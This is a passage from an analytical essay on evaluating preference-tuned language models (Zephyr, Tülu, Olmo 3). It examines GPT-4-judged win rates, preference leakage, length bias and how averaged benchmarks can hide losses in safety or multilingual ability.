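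For supervised fine-tuning, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A first model trained on the whole set capitalized words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the user had asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

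The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that the four models answering each prompt were drawn at random from a pool of 17, and that GPT-4 rated the resulting 255,864 answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the Zephyr team took the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-rated answer because they wanted more variety and a harder task for DPO.

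The released model was trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT and three epochs of DPO, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The recipe used no human labels and did not require the model to generate answers during training, so a small academic group could afford to copy it.

### The scores

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
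|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 7.34 | 90.60% | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | 6.84 | not listed | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.66% | 69.8 | 44.9 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | 7.71 | not listed | 65.0 | 54.8 |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 70B | not listed | 95.57% | 69.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37% | not listed | not listed |
| Claude 2 | undisclosed | 8.06 | 91.36% | not listed | not listed |
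| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28% | not listed | not listed |

Zephyr scored higher than the other 7B models on both chat benchmarks. In the abstract, the team singled out Zephyr's MT-Bench lead over Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with a great deal of human feedback. Llama 2-Chat was ahead on AlpacaEval. If we treat the results as independent, the AlpacaEval gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and so is the MT-Bench gap if each score has the standard error of 0.22 guessed at earlier. Together, the two benchmarks do not show which model GPT-4 preferred.

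The AlpacaEval column has some odd results near the top. Zephyr scores above GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the open model Xwin-LM 70B scores slightly above GPT-4. The scores are win rates against text-davinci-003, which strong models beat nine times out of ten, so there was little room to tell those models apart. Tunstall and colleagues urged care with their AlpacaEval comparison because its prompts may not represent advanced use, and they noted that Zephyr was much worse than the proprietary models at math and coding.

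The team also ran four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Zephyr beat the other 7B models on all four but trailed Llama 2-Chat 70B on every one except TruthfulQA. Its TruthfulQA score is suspect because UltraFeedback contains some of that test's questions, as Lambert pointed out in his Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* (November 2023). The team claims in a heading that DPO improves academic performance, but their table omits the base model and the SFT model, so a reader cannot tell what DPO added.

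### What DPO added

To separate the effects of the training steps, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B in four ways and ran both chat benchmarks on each resulting model. The last row below shows the released model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76% (1.63) |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% (1.23) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54% (1.44) |
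| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO for one epoch | 7.00 | 86.07% (1.22) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO for three epochs | 7.34 | 90.60% (1.03) |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the chat format, and its answers ended in strings of the markers that separate speakers' turns.

One epoch of DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.42 points, about a quarter of the standard error of the difference. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both benchmarks, which is wrong for AlpacaEval. They also write that extra SFT on the top-rated answers had no impact, although it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 points, or almost four standard errors.

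The released model is better evidence for DPO. Its AlpacaEval win rate is 5 points above the SFT model's, about three standard errors, so GPT-4 very probably preferred its answers. But most of that gain came after the model had memorized the training pairs. The team reports perfect accuracy on them after one epoch and was surprised that further training did not hurt the benchmark scores.

The training log in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card gives some idea of what the extra epochs did. On pairs held out of training, the DPO loss rose from about 0.53 at the end of the first epoch to 0.75 at the end of the third, above the 0.69 at which DPO starts. The final model still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, so the high loss must come from confident mistakes on the rest. Dividing the logged rewards by β gives an average log ratio of about −45 for the preferred answers and −83 for the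 rejected ones. Both had become far less likely than under the SFT model, and the loss on the training pairs had fallen only because the probability of the rejected answers fell further. Rafailov and colleagues had plotted reward against this kind of drift for DPO, but the Zephyr paper has no such plot.

In his Interconnects post, Lambert doubted that the choice of three epochs meant much. One and three epochs of DPO differed by 0.34 on MT-Bench, and he wrote that people often thought differences of this size were within the noise, that longer training may not really have changed the model, and that labs commonly just take the highest score. The team had tried one to three epochs of each step, up to nine combinations. If nine equally good models had scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best would beat the average by about 0.3 through luck alone. The 4.5-point rise on AlpacaEval is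 harder to explain by luck.

### From a score to "intent alignment"

Tunstall and colleagues introduce the term when they report that users had noticed distilled models were not "intent aligned", by which they mean that the models did not behave in line with users' preferences. They say this property is hard to quantify, but that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval target it and produce scores that correlate closely with human ratings. In the results they claim only that DPO improves "chat capabilities", but in the abstract they describe the same scores as "significantly improved intent alignment".

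Zephyr thus equates intent with preference, and preference with a GPT-4 score. The three often agree. In one example, which the paper labels as cherry-picked, a startup invests $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model gives the total as $16,000, while the DPO model correctly gives $12,000. But a user who wants the right total may still prefer a confident, well-organized wrong answer to a terse correct one, especially if checking it takes work. The correlation with human ratings does not settle whether the scores measure intent, because those ratings were also preferences and the correlation came from ranking models that mostly differed widely in quality.

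The Zephyr team state that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and did not consider safety, such as whether the model gives harmful or illegal advice. When they asked the SFT and DPO models for a scam text message, both wrote one, though the DPO model added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

According to Hugging Face's model card, removing the training datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score but also made the model likely to produce problematic text when asked to. The same step thus improved the score that the paper presents as alignment while making the model less aligned in the broad sense. Lambert later noted that Zephyr was the clearest outlier on ToxiGen, a test of how readily a model produces toxic text, and linked this to the filtering of refusals. He did not think this was a serious fault in a model released as raw weights, since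 whoever deploys it can add a filter.

### GPT-4 as both labeler and judge

A simple model illustrates the circularity problem. Suppose GPT-4's rating of an answer is q + g, where q is quality that people would also value and g comes from features that raise only GPT-4's rating, such as a certain tone or layout. Training on pairs ranked by q + g teaches the model to raise both, by Δq and Δg. Human judges reward only Δq, but GPT-4 as judge rewards Δq + Δg, so a higher win rate from GPT-4 could come from any split between the two.

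Dubois and colleagues had already run into this problem in AlpacaFarm. Tunstall and colleagues list the use of GPT-4 as evaluator as the main limitation of their study, because of its known bias towards models distilled from it and towards verbose but potentially incorrect answers. (A preference for length is a problem even when the labeler and the judge are unrelated.)

In a more pointed Interconnects post, Lambert suggested that using GPT-4 both to rate the UltraFeedback pairs and to judge both benchmarks could count as a "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". In ordinary contamination, test questions get into the training data, as with TruthfulQA, and a text search can find them. Here, GPT-4's preferences get into the training data even if no benchmark questions do.

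One row of the ablation is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that training on answers GPT-4 rates highly is enough to raise a model's scores from GPT-4. The answers for the extra round of SFT were also selected using GPT-4's ratings, and that round lowered both scores. However, the 17 models in the pool may simply have written worse answers than those in the GPT-3.5 Turbo dialogues used for the first round.

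### How large the effect is

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favors student models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used each set of answers for SFT on two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They then compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with each of the three larger models as the judge.

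Their measure looks at how far two judges differ about the same pair of students. Write w(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The inflation for model i is

[w(i, i) − m(i)] / m(i), where m(i) = [w(i, i) + w(i, j)] / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average of the inflation for i and for j. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The mean is about 46%, so the inflation for GPT-4o is 19.9%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 16.9%, and the leakage score is 18.4%. For two evenly matched students, a score of 18% means that each judge adds about 9 points to its own student's win rate, relative to the average of the two judges.

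To see what the effect depends on, Li and colleagues varied the setup for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Setup | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT, with a judge from the same series as the teacher | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| SFT, with a judge from another series of the same family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
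| DPO on pairs that the judge labeled | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| No training, with the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The DPO experiment is the closest to Zephyr. Its models first had SFT on human-written data, and GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, so the teacher could pass on its preferences only through those choices. The average score of 5.2% is equivalent to about 2.6 points of win rate for evenly matched students. On AlpacaEval 2 alone it is about 1.4 points, which may not be distinguishable from zero. The measured gap between the two judges' win rates is about 2.7 points, and its standard error would be about 1.9 points if the judges disagreed on 30% of the 805 prompts (an assumed figure).

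Zephyr also learned from text by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model from the same family as its judge. The nearest match in the table, SFT with a judge from another series, has a leakage score of only 2.8%, so leakage probably accounts for some but not all of Zephyr's 5-point gain on AlpacaEval. This estimate is rough because the scores come from other models and another version of the benchmark. An exact estimate would require new judgments of Zephyr's answers.

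When DPO is compared with one of its variants, much of the inflation cancels if both methods train on the same GPT-4-rated pairs, because both pick up some of GPT-4's preferences. The comparison is misleading only if one method picks up more of those preferences than the other. That is quite possible when one method fits the pairs more aggressively, but Li and colleagues tested only ordinary DPO.

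The leakage seems to come mostly from style. Judges could not recognize their own students' answers much better than chance, yet a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. This test used Gemini 2.0 as the judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. The scores before rewriting were close to the original ones, which makes this a small replication by the same team.

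These results have several limitations. All of the large scores involve Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students, and the DPO experiment used only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. Because a leakage score alone cannot show which of two judges is biased, Li and colleagues had three people judge 100 questions. Measured against those human judgments, Gemini favored its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. Evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. The team also chose base models without instruction tuning so that the students would start free of other models' preferences, but this is hard to verify for Mistral 7B because its maker has disclosed nothing about the training data, according to the European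 Open Source AI Index's *Zephyr* entry.

More fundamentally, the leakage score compares language models only with one another. If GPT-4o and Gemini equally favor something that people don't, the score does not reflect it. The inflation relative to human judgment could therefore be larger than any value in the table.

### The case for trusting GPT-4's preferences

Defenders of the practice can reply that g is small next to q. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, so a model that learns GPT-4's preferences is mostly learning human ones. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) offered evidence about the training data. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's ratings and used it to predict human choices in four datasets, covering web-based question answering, summaries, assistant dialogues and Reddit posts. They concluded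 from its accuracy that UltraFeedback is "highly consistent with human preference". Lambert, despite his 2023 remark, now teaches that AI feedback works just as well as human feedback for methods like DPO.

This is a good argument for training on GPT-4's ratings, but a weaker one for using GPT-4 to grade the result. Optimization pushes a model towards whatever the ratings reward, even where GPT-4's preferences consistently differ from people's. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers a model writes after training on the same preferences.

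Tests scored without a judge model are more useful here, because GPT-4's preferences cannot affect them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a rerun of DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs with a newer starting model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose by 3.9 points and the IFEval score by 2.5, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 3.0. Training on UltraFeedback therefore produces some gains that do not depend on GPT-4's approval.

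In the same experiments, a different rule for choosing which answers to pair, called MaxMin, raised the win rate by 28.9 points, nearly ten times as much as the original pairs did. It also raised the TruthfulQA score by 15.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the original pairs. But it raised the GSM8K score by only 2.2 points, and the score on IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model follows instructions, fell 1.6 points below the starting model's. The win rate alone would have suggested a large improvement in instruction following.

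## The Tülu series: the win rate as one column among many

Since June 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab, has published a series of open chat models called Tülu. The Tülu reports list win rates in the same table as tests of knowledge, math, coding and other skills, so readers can see what else changes when preference optimization raises a win rate. Most of these other tests need no judge model. Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, and led the Tülu 3 report.

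### Tülu 1: what GPT-4 preferred

In mid-2023, developers of several open chat models advertised them as comparable to ChatGPT, usually after testing them on a few tasks with a language model as judge. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tested such models more broadly. The researchers fine-tuned LaMA models on 12 public instruction datasets and on mixtures of them, and called the models trained on the broadest mixture Tülu. They used only SFT, so the paper provides evidence about the win rate as a measure, but not about DPO.

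The main table has six columns: AlpacaEval 1, MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, HumanEval and TydiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. The rows below show some of the models with 13 billion parameters.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 1 | MMLU | GSM8K | TydiQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | not tested | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | not given |
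| FLAN V2 (older language tasks, short answers) | 3.2% | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 29.8 |
| CoT (worked reasoning steps) | 6.0% | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 33.9 |
| Open Assistant (volunteers' conversations) | 58.1% | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 36.9 |
| ShareGPT (conversations that chatbot users shared) | 70.5% | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| Tülu mixture | 56.5% | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Anyone choosing training data by win rate would have picked ShareGPT and discarded CoT, even though training on CoT nearly tripled the untuned model's math score. ShareGPT's advantage in win rate was so large that the 13B model trained on it had a higher win rate than the 65B Tülu model, which won 61.8%.

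Wang and colleagues then looked for what the high win rates had in common. Across the 13B models, the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its win rate. They also built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates were generally too high, but a linear fit to GPT-4's win rates explained 91% of the variation across all the models.

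The team did not think that GPT-4 just counts tokens. Some of these models had learned from datasets whose answers average about 30 tokens, and a one-line answer to a request for a travel blog post is worse than a full one. Length and quality therefore rise together across these models, and a correlation cannot separate them. The count also combines length with variety, so it's unclear which of those GPT-4 rewards. But a rule that ignores whether an answer is correct reproduced most of the differences in win rate, so differences like these are poor evidence that one model is more often right than another.

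For the human evaluation, 18 Ai2 researchers and University of Washington students judged answers to 332 prompts from two of the five prompt sets that make up AlpacaEval. They compared Tülu 65B with ChatGPT, Tülu 7B, and a 65B model trained only on human-written datasets. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it met the request without significant errors or repetition. Then they chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

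Two raters judged each of about 120 examples. They agreed on acceptability 84% of the time and on preference 72% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. These figures are hard to compare because raters who accept most answers will often agree by chance. For example, if each rater independently accepted 80% of answers, they would agree 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues took the 72% as a warning that human evaluations with few examples, including some in earlier papers, might not be reliable enough.

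The human preferences largely matched AlpacaEval, but the test was easy because the win rates of the two models in each pair differed by 13 to 22 points. In a harder case, Tülu 7B had a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), yet people found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. The evaluators never compared these two models side by side, so the conflict may arise partly because acceptability and preference are different questions. Acceptability is still worth measuring, and the human studies for DPO and KTO asked only which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues concluded that preferences judged by a model should count only as part of a larger evaluation.

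### Tülu 2: DPO at 70 billion parameters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues added DPO to the recipe in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (November 2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on a new mixture of about 326,000 examples, then trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, using Zephyr's hyperparameters. They described their 70B model as the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale. The table below shows the change in each score, in points, from SFT to DPO.

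| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic answers, lower is better) | −6.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average, with ToxiGen reversed | +2.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

(The 7B average is recalculated from the other rows. The paper gives +1.6, which doesn't match them.)

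At 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, while TydiQA fell from 53.6 to 35.8. The other changes are small, and some are probably noise. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests they come from the same 200-question sample that Wang and colleagues used. On 200 questions, a drop of 1.5 points is three more wrong answers, and the standard error is about 3 points.

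In the introduction, Ivison and colleagues write that DPO improved AlpacaEval performance by an average of 13% "without degrading model capabilities". The 13% is a relative gain, or about 10 points of win rate. The claim about capabilities is fair for most of the table but wrong for multilingual question answering, as they acknowledge later in the paper.

The Tülu 2 paper attributes the drop in TydiQA scores after DPO to training data that is mostly English, and suggests adding other languages. Part of the drop may instead come from how TydiQA is scored. It gives credit for word overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score, and DPO made the 70B model's AlpacaEval answers 40% longer on average. The Tülu 1 results fit this explanation. Training on Open Assistant, which contains conversations in many languages, lowered the TydiQA score by 10 points, while training on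 FLAN's short answers raised it. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop is lost ability and how much is wordiness, but a table with only chat benchmarks would have hidden both.

The comparison omits TruthfulQA. The team left it out wherever a model trained on UltraFeedback appeared, because of the contamination that also makes Zephyr's score suspect.

Even the two chat benchmarks gave conflicting results for the smallest model. DPO raised the 7B model's AlpacaEval win rate by 11 points, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.30 to 6.27. The 70B model's MT-Bench score rose from 7.49 to 7.89, with gains in reasoning, roleplay and extraction and a small loss in coding. Each category has only ten questions, so the category differences are rough.

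The team also reran Zephyr, fixing the judge as GPT-4-0613 because AlpacaEval did not specify a version at the time. Zephyr's win rate was 86.3%, compared with 90.6% in its own paper. The model and prompts were the same, but the 4-point difference is about as large as the gain from Zephyr's second and third epochs of DPO. A new model's win rate may therefore not be comparable with one copied from another paper.

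In his Interconnects post, Lambert described how the team chose the length of training. The 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and by another 4 in the second. The third epoch was only marginally better, but the team went with it "for mostly vibes reasons". As with Zephyr, he doubted that such small gains meant much. The team had only one full run at this size. The published tables compare the SFT model with the final one, so they don't show whether a shorter run would have kept more of the multilingual score.

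### Tülu 3: development tests and unseen tests

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made those decisions more carefully in the next report, *Tülu 3*. They split their evaluation into a development set, which guided their choices of data and methods, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. AlpacaEval 2 is in the development set. The unseen set has a different win-rate benchmark, HREF, and a variant of IFEval with other kinds of instructions. The split can reveal when a recipe fits the development tests too closely, but the unseen set has no safety test.

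The training has three stages: SFT, DPO and what the team calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, software rather than a judge model checks each answer, and the model being trained gets a fixed reward if the answer is confirmed correct and nothing otherwise. This works for math problems with a known answer and for instructions that a program can check.

The development set has 12 rows, including one that averages six safety tests. These are the scores after each stage for the two models the team first released, both trained from Llama 3.1, on a selection of the rows:

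| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 26.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
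| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 rows | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO did more in Tülu 3 than in Tülu 2. At 8 billion parameters, it raised the math scores and IFEval by 8 to 10 points each, which GPT-4's preferences as a judge cannot explain. However, the team had targeted some of its training data at these tests. It wrote preference prompts with the kinds of constraints found in IFEval, and the last training stage used math and instruction-following tasks of the same types as the benchmarks. The gains on those benchmarks therefore partly reflect training on similar tasks, which the unseen evaluation set is meant to check for.

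The safety score, the table's only direct measure of safety, matters most for claims about alignment. DPO nearly tripled the 8B model's win rate but lowered its safety score by 6 points. The 70B model's safety score fell by 5 points. These models became better aligned only in the narrow sense of winning a judge's preference, and a reader who saw only the AlpacaEval 2 results would have missed the decline in safety.

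Another experiment in the report bears on the circularity problem in Zephyr, where GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results. The team had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained with DPO on each set of labels. AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranged from 18.6% to 21.5%. Labels from GPT-4 Turbo, in a later version than the one AlpacaEval 2 uses as its judge, gave 20.6%, while those from Llama 3.1 405B gave 21.5%. Labels from the judge's own family gave no visible advantage, though there could still be an effect of a point or two, which would fit the small leakage that Li and colleagues measured for DPO.

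### Choosing a method by the average

Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, with SimPO (a 2024 variant that needs no reference model) and with a length-normalized version of DPO. The last of these divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

L = −average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Dividing by the answer's length turns a sum over tokens into a per-token average, so a long answer no longer gets a large log ratio just because it is long. β values are not comparable between the two versions. For a 250-token answer, β = 5 in the normalized loss has the same effect as β = 0.02 in ordinary DPO.

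All the runs used UltraFeedback and started from the same early SFT model. For each run, the report gives only the average over the development set.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | 1 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

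The team adopted length-normalized DPO because only it beat the starting model, and because they preferred a simple, fast method to a longer investigation of PPO. The win rate affected the choice only as one part of the average.

This is weak evidence that length normalization is better. It got six runs to ordinary DPO's one, and the six averaged 54.1, below DPO's single result. Its best run trained for one epoch, and the same settings with three epochs scored 53.4. Ordinary DPO trained for three epochs, as in Zephyr, and might have gained as much from a shorter run. The differences between settings were larger than most of the differences between methods, which would be just as much of a problem in a table of win rates.

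The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show which method had the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, as a chat-only paper would. SimPO could have been well ahead on chat and still had the lowest average.

The team mostly followed the average when choosing preference data, too, but also used some judgment. The mixture it adopted for the 8B model appears to have the second-highest average among the candidates, at 61.99 against 62.27 for the highest. This mixture includes an extra set of instruction-following pairs, which the team kept to help performance on IFEval.

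### What an average can bury

Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters is the simplest example. Its average fell by 1.7 points after DPO because of its score on TydiQA, a multilingual benchmark. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by 1.0. Someone who wants an English-language assistant has good reason to ignore that score, but it may be nearly the only relevant one for someone who works in Finnish or Swahili.

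The Tülu 3 tables include a similar case from outside Ai2, Nemotron 70B, which was trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate is 66.1%, about double the original model's 33.4%. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, evidently favored the new answers much more, but the model's average score is 2.1 points lower, with losses of 9 points on GSM8K and 8 on IFEval. Some of these losses may be superficial, since Lambert and colleagues warn that many low scores in the tables come from models not following the test's format.

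Small gains in preference are even harder to see in an average. If a method raises the win rate by 6 points and changes nothing else, a 12-row average rises by half a point, which is less than the effect of most hyperparameter changes in the method comparison. Such an average is poorly suited to detecting the improvements that papers on DPO variants usually claim.

An average that gives every row the same weight isn't neutral either. AlpacaEval 2 is one row in 12, but it moves much further than the others during DPO and accounts for 43% of the 8B model's gain in that stage and 54% of the 70B model's. A single row can also decide a comparison between models. In the Tülu 2 table, Zephyr and the 7B Tülu model with DPO have nearly the same win rate, 86.3% and 85.1%, but their averages are almost 10 points apart. Nearly all of that gap comes from ToxiGen, where Zephyr wrote toxic text in response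 to 64% of the prompts and Tülu to 0.5%. Without ToxiGen, the averages are 49.3 for Zephyr and 50.1 for Tülu. Whether Tülu was much better or about the same depends on how much a reader cares about toxicity, a value judgment that is implicit in the average.

Readers can check the headline claims against the rows of the results table. Lambert and colleagues write that their models outperform other open models of the same size, but Qwen 2.5 7B has a higher average than Tülu 3 8B, 66.5 against 65.1. The rows also show that a win rate can be a misleading measure of a model's overall performance. Magpie 8B has the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate in the 8B comparison, at 49.0%, but the lowest average. It solved 5.1% of the MATH problems, though format errors may be part of the reason.

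### Olmo 3: one row in sixteen

By the end of 2025, Ai2 was applying a similar sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to its own base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) still reports length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the only chat benchmark among the 16 in its main results table. AlpacaEval was one of six columns for Tülu 1 and one of 12 rows for Tülu 3.

The additions are mostly harder tests with checkable answers. They include AIME (a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench for programming, ZebraLogic for logic puzzles, and IFBench, a second test of instruction following. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has moved into the main table from Tülu 3's unseen set. GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the safety row are gone, and the loss of the safety row matters for readers interested in alignment in the broad sense. The table no longer gives an overall average.

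The flagship model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, writes out its reasoning before answering. It beats the older Qwen 2.5 32B on all 15 of the other benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin (78.1 to 13.4 on the 2025 AIME problems), but loses on AlpacaEval 2, 69.1% to 81.9%. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, solves 92.6% of the MATH problems but has a win rate of only 26.2%. Most of AlpacaEval's prompts are everyday requests, so a model can get much better at hard problems without answering everyday requests in a way that a judge prefers. Likewise, a win rate of 82% is little evidence that a model can do difficult mathematics.

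These win rates should not be compared with those in the Tülu 3 report. Qwen 2.5 72B has a win rate of 47.7% there, while the 32B version has 81.9% here. A change of judge or settings is a more likely explanation than the smaller model being that much better.

For pretraining decisions, Ettinger and colleagues have also moved away from treating every benchmark alike. They group tasks that test similar skills, add examples to the noisy ones and drop some. This reduces the noise in an average, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

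Olmo 3 also comes in an Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning. For its DPO stage, the team adjusted answer lengths in the preference data to encourage concise responses, because they judged that typical users want short answers quickly.

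## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: repairing the measure in 2024

Preference training tends to make answers longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate by making a model wordier. In April 2024, AlpacaEval's developers published a statistical correction for this bias, the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

### Why longer answers win

A judge can easily see that the longer of two answers covers a point the shorter one leaves out, but finding a mistake in the longer answer takes more knowledge and effort. AlpacaEval's validation data showed that people also prefer longer answers to some extent.

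GPT-4 doesn't seem to reward length for its own sake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times. The tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with the same model's ordinary answers. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost, but answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage won more often. They concluded that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information.

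### Why preference training lengthens answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO in three settings: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, labeled by people), Stack (technical questions, labeled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic labels). They used AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators to measure win rates against the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
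|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

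To get the third row, the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from answers moving to longer buckets, and only 2% came from higher rewards within buckets. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from the two models had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a more conservative run where the lengths overlapped more.

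The length-only reward replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. The formula contains no information about quality, yet training on it produced nearly the same win rates as training on the learned reward model, so a reader could not have told from the win rates alone which model had learned from preferences.

But the judges' length bias cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

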